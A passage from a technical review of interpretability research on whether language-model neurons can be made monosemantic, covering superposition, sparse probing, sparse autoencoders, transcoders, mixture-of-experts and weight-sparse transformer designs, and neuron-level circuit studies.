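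The number of learned features also depends on the size of the dictionary. There was one feature for base64 with 512 directions and three with 4,096. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting, and acknowledged that there might be no correct number of features to find. Learned directions did not remove this difficulty, which the SoLU team had already met when a hexadecimal neuron split into neurons for single characters.

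### What sparse probing found in larger models

A one-layer model is much simpler than the models people use. Earlier in 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues had searched for more than 100 features among the neurons of seven ordinary language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier to detect a feature using at most k neurons. If k = 1 is enough, one neuron tracks the feature closely, but if the classifier needs more, the feature may be spread across several neurons.

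Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons that looked monosemantic, including neurons in the middle layers that responded to a particular context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go code. Switching off a single French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 percent.

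In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to their separate words. Many neurons seemed almost perfect at first, but on a wider range of text they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, because the phrase activated all three and their other triggers did not overlap. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

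Compound terms suit this kind of code because there are far too many two-word phrases for each to have its own neuron, and only one can end at any given token, so their features are never active at the same time. A context such as French applies to nearly every token in a passage and affects many predictions, which would make a dedicated neuron worthwhile. This matches the toy models, where the most important features kept their own neurons longest.

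Probing can't conclusively show that a feature is in superposition or that a neuron has only one meaning. If several neurons detect a feature better than one does, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features. For example, a classifier for athletes could be adding up separate neurons for different sports. Testing a neuron on a random sample also can't rule out rare extra meanings. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score much.

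Gurnee and colleagues concluded that superposition was important to the models' success, and that attempts to remove it were probably either hiding it or unlikely to produce competitive models. They reached this view some months before Anthropic's team published its reasons for giving up on monosemantic architectures.

### The case for abandoning neurons

The team's case combines four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

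Superposition leaves an ordinary model without a complete set of interpretable neurons. Plenty of published data supports this, including the low ratings for neurons, the "social security" example and Nanda's finding that most learned directions are spread over many neurons. The claim is about the layer as a whole, so it is compatible with the French and Go neurons. It is still an inference that superposition is the main cause of polysemantic neurons.

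Removing superposition does not make the neurons monosemantic. The evidence for this is mostly Bricken and colleagues' report on their one-hot models, for which they published no measurements, and their four-feature example. They also wrote, without giving data, that the equal-loss monosemantic solutions from the 2022 toy models seemed specific to that task when they tried more realistic tasks.

Strong activations are a poor guide to what a neuron means. Good evidence for this includes the BERT study and a neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined closely. This weakens the evidence from the SoLU ratings, but it doesn't show that SoLU neurons are as hard to interpret as ordinary ones, because neither Anthropic study rated SoLU neurons over their whole range of activations.

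Better units than neurons can be found in a finished model without making it perform worse. The published comparison of learned features with neurons supports this directly, at least for one small model. However, the search takes a lot of compute. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary 100 times as large as a layer of 10,000 neurons would need an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might take more compute than training the original model.

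Learned features were much easier to interpret than neurons, and using them requires no change to the model. These claims are the better documented ones, and they are enough to justify the team's decision to use learned features for studying ordinary language models. Only the stronger conclusion, that no architecture can make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, depends on the unpublished one-hot experiments.

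### Learned directions since 2023

Knowing which features are active doesn't explain how one layer computes them from another, because each learned direction usually involves many neurons and their activation functions. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider and sparser layer trained to produce the same output from the same input. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of its output direction and the later feature's input direction. The researchers could work backwards from a feature, keeping only the largest contributions, to draw a graph of how it became active. In a blind comparison, they found 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an autoencoder. But they judged features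 by the examples that activated them most strongly, the practice that had misled researchers about neurons. In 2025 Anthropic developed the graph method into attribution graphs for larger models.

Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some of the researchers who worked most on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of how well probes detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one with about 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar disguises. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team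 made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it still found them useful for spotting flaws in datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot such flaws just as well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda described the DeepMind team's wider move away from trying to understand models completely.

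Autoencoders also may not find the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) broke learned features down further, and one for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A complete list of features also seems far off. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million features included some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model also knew about small coffee shops there. He estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, and thought the rarest might never be found. This is a serious problem for the original safety goal of listing every feature, but it doesn't favour a return to neurons. The linear probes that beat autoencoders in the DeepMind test also use learned directions, and the test did not include individual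 neurons.

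## Later architectures built for interpretable units, 2024–2026

Between 2024 and 2026, some researchers continued to change the model itself, building mixtures of experts meant to be interpretable, layers whose experts are single neurons, and transformers in which almost every weight is zero. The language models among these all learned by predicting the next token, and Bricken and colleagues had concluded that no architecture could make every neuron monosemantic in a model trained that way.

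### Mixtures of experts

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a mixture of experts might need less superposition, because it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in image classifiers. They removed one expert's contribution at a time and measured how much accuracy the model lost on each class of image. Removing an expert with a single meaning would hurt only one class, and the experts came closer to this as their number grew. But the study tested whole experts, so it doesn't show whether individual neurons became easier to interpret.

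Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, looked at neurons. They started from the fact that a mixture of experts is mathematically equivalent to one very wide MLP layer. If expert j has activations z⁽ʲ⁾ and the router gives it weight ω_j, we can string all the experts' activations together:

$$z = (\omega_1 z^{(1)},\ \omega_2 z^{(2)},\ \ldots,\ \omega_M z^{(M)}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

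An expert the router doesn't choose has weight 0, so all its entries in z are 0. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each are therefore equivalent to one layer of 16,384 neurons. If the router chooses two experts per token, at most 4,096 of those neurons can be active for any token.

MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts design, adds two changes meant to make activations sparser. The experts use ReLU, which outputs exact zeros, instead of GeLU, which almost never does. The router also favours experts likely to have few active neurons. It estimates each expert's sparsity by treating the expert's input weights as draws from a normal distribution, which avoids running every expert first.

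The researchers trained eight-layer models on records of chess games, read one character at a time. Chess is convenient because anyone can work out the true board position and compare it with the neurons. The coverage score is calculated by finding the neuron that best detects each fact about the position, then averaging those neurons' F1 scores over all the facts. A neuron's F1 is 1 only if it fires in all the right cases and no others. A second score, reconstruction, measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons. The models compared had the same number of active parameters per token.

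| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard mixture of experts, which was not designed to be interpretable, has nearly the same coverage as MoE-X. MoE-X is clearly ahead only on reconstruction, and almost all of that lead comes from its ReLU experts. The reconstruction score was 0.829 with ReLU experts and an ordinary router, but only 0.740 with MoE-X's special router alone.

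Monet ("mixture of monosemantic experts"), a 2024 design, and SoLU scored below the ordinary transformer on both measures. The result is awkward for SoLU, but it comes from one layer of a small chess model, and the measures don't count a neuron whose clear meaning isn't on the list of board facts. Yang and colleagues concluded that many claims of improved interpretability lacked strong evidence, which seems right.

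The paper's own comparison also has a weakness, because coverage depends on the best neuron for each fact, and the Switch and MoE-X models had four times as many neurons to search as the ordinary transformer. Their scores could be somewhat higher even if their typical neuron were no easier to interpret. In a separate experiment, an ordinary dense layer with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. Much of the benefit seems to come from width, with routing mainly reducing the computation that a wide layer needs. This fits the 2022 argument quite well.

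Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on 10 billion tokens of web text. The smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4 on a standard test set, compared with 22.8 for a GPT-2 model and 18.4 for the standard mixture of experts. It should have beaten GPT-2, since it used 180 million active parameters to GPT-2's 124 million. To measure interpretability, they had one language model explain a neuron and then judge, from the explanation, which passages would activate it. The passages came from every tenth of the neuron's activation range, so the test didn't rely only on the strongest examples. The smaller MoE-X's neurons scored about as well as the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. The larger MoE-X scored higher, but it was compared with an autoencoder trained on the smaller GPT-2, so model size may explain some of the difference.

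*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies sparse probing, the method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, to mixture-of-experts and dense language models. In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often detected a concept almost as well as a larger group could. In dense models, a single neuron did much worse, and some concepts were hard to detect at all. The paper presents this as evidence that routing reduces superposition.

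The probing results match the direction of the 2022 argument's prediction. But probing selects the best neuron for each chosen concept, and a mixture of experts may offer more neurons to choose from. Probing also leaves out neurons that match no concept on the list. So there is decent evidence that mixtures of experts have more neurons that track one concept, but no evidence that all their neurons do.

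Nor do mixtures of experts escape the four-feature example from 2023. They still train on the usual loss and only make neurons less scarce.

### Experts made of one neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron and removed its activation function. The layer, called sgatlin, has a large pool of neurons, from which a gating network picks eight for each token. If z is the token's vector, the output is

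$$\sum_{i\ \text{chosen}} g_i\,w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot z)$$

Each chosen neuron takes the dot product of z with its input direction, multiplies it by the gating weight g_i, and scales its output direction by the result. The full layer sums these outputs within each pool of neurons, then adds the sums from several pools.

The neurons can be linear because the selection among them is nonlinear. A different z can select different neurons, so the layer as a whole doesn't reduce to a single matrix. But once the selection is fixed, each sum is a matrix of rank at most eight, which people can study with ordinary linear algebra.

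Removing the activation function also improved performance. A model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 18.2 without one, and between 20.6 and 21.1 with any of three common functions. A possible reason is that ReLU would set any chosen neuron with a negative input to zero, which is a serious waste when only eight are chosen. That can't fully explain the result, since the other two functions, which are smoother, hurt performance nearly as much.

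The gating network avoids much of the computation normally needed to choose eight neurons from a huge pool. It scores two short lists and combines them, so a pool of a million neurons needs only 2,000 scores. Yang and colleagues suspected that a similar shortcut had hurt Monet, because it ties the scores of different experts together.

Schug compared the design with two dense layers and two mixtures of experts at four computing budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. He reported that replacing ordinary MLP layers with sgatlin improved perplexity across these budgets. This is encouraging, but present-day chips are built for dense layers, and Schug acknowledged that equal operations don't mean equal training time.

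The evidence on interpretability is much more limited and comes from a four-layer model trained on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. Schug treated the gating weights for a token as representing the computation the layer performs there, and looked for other tokens with similar weights. For "dog", he found tokens such as "kitten" and "bunny", and for the name "Max", he found other names. For "wore", even the best matches were not very close and had no obvious connection.

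He then tested whether the choice of neurons affects what the model recalls. From the stories he extracted pairs such as "turtle" and "slow". He ran the model on "The turtle was" but replaced the gating weights with those from a sentence about a different noun, and measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. If m is the score of the original adjective minus that of the other one, the effect is

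$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{other}}-m_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it has the same effect as changing the noun itself. Replacing the gating weights at the noun had more effect than replacing them at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun. Among single layers, replacing the weights in the second had the largest effect, and replacing them in all four layers at once had a much larger effect. Schug described the effects as moderate overall and thought that other parts of the model might also store these facts.

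None of this shows what a single neuron means. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from a pool of only a thousand, so a combination can have a clear meaning even if each of its neurons also belongs to many unrelated combinations. This was true of the three neurons that jointly detected "social security" in an ordinary model.

This analysis could also miss features, because each neuron's dot product picks up every feature whose direction overlaps with the neuron's input direction, and no ReLU removes weak interference. The gating weights show which neurons are on, but not what passes through them. So sgatlin has shown that a very sparse layer can be competitive in small models, but not that its neurons are monosemantic.

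### Transformers with almost no connections

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried making the connections sparse instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily be part of a pattern spread over many neurons.

After every training step, the researchers kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model, whose weights were mostly nonzero, and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept over the first half of training. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. Most of their models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and were trained on Python code.

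Weight sparsity can also make the residual stream's individual coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels, worth interpreting. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no privileged basis, but in a weight-sparse transformer, rotating the stream would fill the surrounding matrices with nonzero entries and exceed the limit on nonzero weights.

The researchers measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They attached a switch to every neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few as possible turned on. Anything switched off was fixed at its average value. They stopped at a loss of 0.15, equivalent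 to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent, and counted the remaining connections.

The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the rest of the model could not do it as well another way.

The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head much later in the model uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections to the model in total.

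Another circuit decides whether one or two brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected mistake is good evidence that they understood the circuit, and better than a plausible label for a neuron.

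### Smaller circuits or cleaner neurons?

A small circuit can include neurons that aren't monosemantic. When Gao and colleagues checked the parts of the quotation mark circuit on varied code, some had only one meaning and others had more. In harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers thought that a little superposition might be inherently useful, or that their models might still be too narrow, since they had thousands of units per layer, while sparse autoencoders often have millions.

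The scarcity of connections in these models helps explain how they got as far as they did despite being trained on cross-entropy. The four-feature example assumes instead that neurons are scarce. A small calculation, which isn't from the paper, shows why this difference matters. Suppose that A, B, C and D each arrive on their own channel, and that the layer can have only two connections in and two out. Biases don't count toward this limit.

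| Arrangement | Connections | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on/off neuron for both A and B | 2 in, 2 out | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| One neuron for A, another for B | 2 in, 2 out | (1/2) ln 2, about 0.35 |

Sharing a neuron between A and B saves no connections and makes them impossible to tell apart. With separate neurons, the network confuses only C and D. Cross-entropy is now lower for the monosemantic arrangement, at least when neurons are either on or off. A neuron with graded output could do equally well by responding to A and B at different strengths, so training no longer favours mixing features but doesn't prevent it.

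One channel in the bracket circuit has graded output, with three meanings that depend on its strength: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. These meanings are closely related, so few people would call the channel polysemantic, but a label that covers only whether it is on or off would not explain how it works.

Gao and colleagues also found that making activations much sparser eventually worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. With sparse weights, more neurons could be active at once without becoming polysemantic. These results agree with the one-hot experiments, in which activation sparsity alone had failed, and suggest that the 2023 conclusion relied too heavily on designs that limited activations.

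Features can't be hidden in weight-sparse models the way they were in SoLU, because a faint pattern spread over hundreds of neurons would need hundreds of connections. But fixing the rest of the model at its average values is a fairly lenient test of a circuit. Gao and colleagues considered a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other, random inputs. Their circuits did not fully pass it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match what the model really computes. If he is right, part of the circuits' simplicity comes from the pruning rather than the model.

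Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters on any text, without using pruning or tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. The rule also had to work on new text.

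| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15 percent |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6 percent |
| Drori, dense | 1.5 percent |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 0.4 percent |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on code, where rules about single tokens may work unusually well. Some of the gap probably arises because removing one weight from a dense model has an effect too small to measure easily, but a sixfold difference between matched models is still substantial.

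Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that depends on meaning or on distant text would fail even if it had a clear purpose, which makes the figures closer to a minimum. (The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent, which doesn't match its table.) Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also looked inside a neuron that responds to numbers and found that its nine input weights had different roles, such as detecting one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. The question of whether "hexadecimal" is one feature or sixteen therefore also arises within a single neuron.

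### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Better training methods could remove some of this extra computation, such as that wasted on the many neurons that stop working during training. The rest is harder to avoid because chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix whose few nonzero entries are scattered at random doesn't divide into such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that models like theirs will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will train a leading model this way. At best, they hope to reach the level of GPT-3.

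In a later post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team described having to train a special model as a drawback they accepted to get clean circuits. The Anthropic team of 2022 had wanted a design that companies would adopt, and weight sparsity falls far short of that goal. It has been more useful for research than SoLU was, though, because it has produced a few complete circuits that people can check connection by connection.

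Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with maps called bridges that translate activations between them at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and applied the corresponding change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder whose learned features are the sparse model's channels, so the redesigned architecture is used to find directions in an ordinary model.

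## Neurons re-examined in ordinary language models, 2026

If the neurons of an ordinary model were usable as they are, researchers would have less need for redesigned models or learned directions. A group at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce made a case for this in January 2026, in a paper it revised in June. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that "MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", where SAEs are sparse autoencoders. (These are not the researchers who studied word senses in 2016.)

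They claimed that few neurons are needed to account for one behaviour, not that each of those neurons has a single meaning. On interpretability, they claimed only that "not all neuron-based representations are uninterpretable".

### Ranking neurons by their effect

The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a language model should prefer "have" to "has". Each test sentence x is paired with a sentence x′ in which the subject is switched between singular and plural, so the other verb is correct. The quantity to explain, m, is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one.

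A neuron's contribution to m is roughly the change in its activation v between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect that a small change in v has on m:

$$\text{attribution} = \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The derivative can poorly estimate the effect of large changes, because a deep network is very nonlinear. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several steps between the two activations. It took ten backward passes in these experiments, and it tends to be noisy in deep models.

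Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP instead, which treats the network as linear around one particular input. Anthropic's team had done something similar in 2021, when it fixed the attention pattern of models without MLP layers. RelP also fixes the divisor in each normalisation step and the gate inside each neuron. In Llama 3.1, the main model in the study, each neuron takes two linear readings of the residual stream, g and u, and computes

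$$a = \text{sigmoid}(g)\cdot g\cdot u$$

Even with the sigmoid held constant, the activation is a product of g and u, so multiplying each of them by its derivative counts the activation twice. If the sigmoid is 1, g is 2 and u is 3, the activation is 6, but g and u each get 6 in credit. RelP halves the credit at every such product, so the attributions add up to the right total.

The linear version of the network serves only to rank the neurons. To test a circuit C of top-ranked neurons, the researchers went back to the original model and held all other neurons at their average activations. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else (C̄) to work normally:

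$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all})-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all})-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(∅) is the result when every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit does the whole task alone, so its faithfulness is 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

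### About 200 neurons

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over four sentence patterns. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and it computes all of them for every token. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller. Two Gemma 2 models gave broadly similar results.

Arora and colleagues attribute the poor performance of neurons in earlier circuit studies to two choices. The first was to treat the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons, even though that output goes directly into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Switching to the layer's hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was the attribution method. With integrated gradients, neurons still did slightly worse than autoencoder features, but RelP closed the gap. The first correction seems especially important, since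 there was never much reason to expect the output coordinates to be meaningful.

The main comparison still rests on one grammatical task with template sentences, and on autoencoders of a few sizes. A short list of neurons also doesn't guarantee a short explanation. When the researchers selected connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, compared with the nine connections in the quotation mark circuit of OpenAI's weight-sparse model.

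The researchers also traced how the chat version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. With the Texas group suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

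That is good evidence that some neurons have large and understandable effects, but we learn little from it about the 234 neurons they left out. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), gathers neurons into groups and has a language model summarise what drives each group and what it affects. The paper repeats some of the analyses on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

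### A sparse basis can still be polysemantic

A circuit can be small even if every neuron in it has many other uses. If Llama 3.1 8B could do 100,000 different tasks, each with a circuit of 200 neurons spread evenly over the model, an average neuron would belong to about 44 circuits. The agreement test can't detect these other uses because it measures only how the neurons contribute to agreement.

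Conversely, a circuit can be large even if all its neurons are monosemantic. For example, a model could store the sum of each pair of whole numbers below 100 in a separate neuron, but its addition circuit would then need 10,000 neurons.

Some neurons in the agreement circuits seem to have several uses. A neuron in this kind of layer can be positive or negative, and the researchers describe the two signs separately. One neuron in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English, which is useful for agreement, and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese plural verb forms meaning "to be able to". Another is positive at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages.

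The results are therefore compatible with the 2023 finding that an ordinary model's neurons don't form a complete set of interpretable units. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still takes that view, describing MLP neurons as entangled and polysemantic. But the circuits are evidence against concluding that neurons are useless for tracing circuits because they are polysemantic. Many researchers had drawn that conclusion without trying a good neuron baseline, and it now looks wrong for at least some tasks. The circuits don't show whether a new architecture could make every neuron monosemantic.

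### Five criteria for one meaning

Part of the disagreement is about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies five criteria that researchers use, and a unit can meet some of them without meeting the others. A unit may count as monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller components.

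Recent papers differ in how they measure whether a unit means one thing. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) scores how well the inputs that activate a unit fit together. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) checks whether a unit's activation reliably corresponds to one pattern of meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a verbal description of a unit predicts its activations on new examples.

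We can apply the criteria to the base64 neuron that Anthropic found in its one-layer SoLU model, and to a neuron in layer 28 of Llama that Arora and colleagues found while studying addition. The judgments in this table are illustrative and don't come from either paper.

| Criterion | Base64 neuron | Addition neuron, when negative |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Yes, for strong firings | Doubtful: years ending in 7, and sums ending in 7 |
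| Reliable detection | Not reported | Good for sums ending in 7, not reported for other text |
| Short description | "Base64 text" | Perhaps "a number ending in 7 comes next" |
| Single causal role | Plausible: makes more base64 likely | Plausible: makes numbers ending in 7 likely |
| Indivisible | Depends on the level of detail | Unknown |

The addition neuron shows that the inputs that activate a neuron can be a misleading guide to what it does. Its automatic description mentions years such as 2017 in texts about presidents or historical timelines, not arithmetic. But 99 percent of the time, its attribution was higher for a sum ending in 7 than for a sum with a different last digit. Both uses make sense if the neuron helps produce numbers that end in 7, though nobody has tested that explanation on varied text. A rater might call the neuron polysemantic because historical dates and addition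 problems have little in common. When its activation is positive, the neuron has a weaker association with sums ending in 6, and its description is about days of the week.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the related example of a loop counter, a unit with a clear role in a computation even though the inputs that activate it may have nothing obvious in common.

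*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. A unit must correspond to a single causal variable in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. It argues that the other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

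Under this definition, the base64 neuron could count as one unit in an explanation of why the model predicts more base64 after base64. It would not count as one unit in an explanation of when the model predicts a digit next, because Anthropic's later dictionary had separate features for base64 letters and digits. It would also not count if its weak activations carried other features through the LayerNorm. The team suspected that SoLU neurons in general did this, but never tested this one for it.

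This definition suits the original safety goal of understanding what models compute, but it is very hard to satisfy. Anthropic's raters judged whether a neuron's strong firings had a short description, sparse probing measures how well neurons detect a feature, and the agreement-circuit experiments measure causal effects on one task. None of these shows that a neuron has only one causal role across everything the model does.

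### Learned features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026), a follow-up by one researcher at Anthropic and one in its fellows programme, supports much of the case for neurons. It compares neurons with transcoders, the sparse replacement layers that underlie Anthropic's attribution graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, and kept only the most strongly active units on each token.

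This split has a mathematical basis. When g is large and positive, the sigmoid is close to 1 and the neuron computes roughly gu. Like xy in the earlier example, gu is proportional to (g + u)² − (g − u)², so it is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. Positive and negative activations therefore respond mainly to different directions in the residual stream.

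Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 6 to 37 percent of the dictionary, depending on model size, but they fired so often that they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of feature activations. That may help reconcile the result with Nanda's 2023 finding that only about 4 percent of learned directions could be explained by a single neuron. Nanda counted each direction once, however often it was active, and studied autoencoders in a much smaller model.

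Features that match neurons are also more reproducible. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points, even a dictionary of a million features had only about 22,000 that reappeared in the other transcoder. About half of the features that reappeared matched neurons, and in the smallest dictionaries more than three quarters did. The instability of the other features could partly reflect poor training, because in one of the two training setups many of them had stayed close to their random starting directions.

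Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced an MLP layer with its most active neurons. This worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than when a transcoder replaced the layer. The transcoder still reproduced the layer's output vector more accurately, which suggests that some of what it reconstructs has little effect on predictions. But attribution graphs built from one set of transcoders scored higher than those built from neurons.

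In an automated test, the neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole range of activation, which fits Anthropic's earlier doubts about judging neurons by their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used no systematic human ratings and concentrated on strong activations in models with at most 27 billion parameters.

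Neurons were weakest on two-word phrases, as one might expect from the "social security" example. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The neurons scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 at separating text with the phrase from text without it. But the text that activated them most almost never contained the phrase, while the text that most activated the transcoder features did in 76 percent of cases. A neuron can therefore meet the detection criterion on a test set and still respond most strongly to something else. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, the text that most activated the neurons contained the phrase more often, in 20 percent of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski attributed the increase to that model's much larger number of neurons.

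### Reading first-layer neurons from the weights

Neuron features were rare in early layers, where neurons have long been hardest to interpret. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found a way to interpret some first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small without collecting the texts that activate them.

He used six attention heads that spread their attention over much of the preceding text. A head gives each earlier token a weight and divides by the total of the weights. That total depends on the whole text, which makes it hard to say what one word contributes. Gibson found that for these heads the total was fairly stable across ordinary texts, so he measured it on a single calibration text and treated it as a constant. With the current token fixed as "the", the context's effect on neuron j is then approximately

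$$\sum_i p_i\,c_j(x_i)$$

where p_i depends only on the position of token x_i, and c_j is a fixed contribution that the model's weights determine for each word in the vocabulary.

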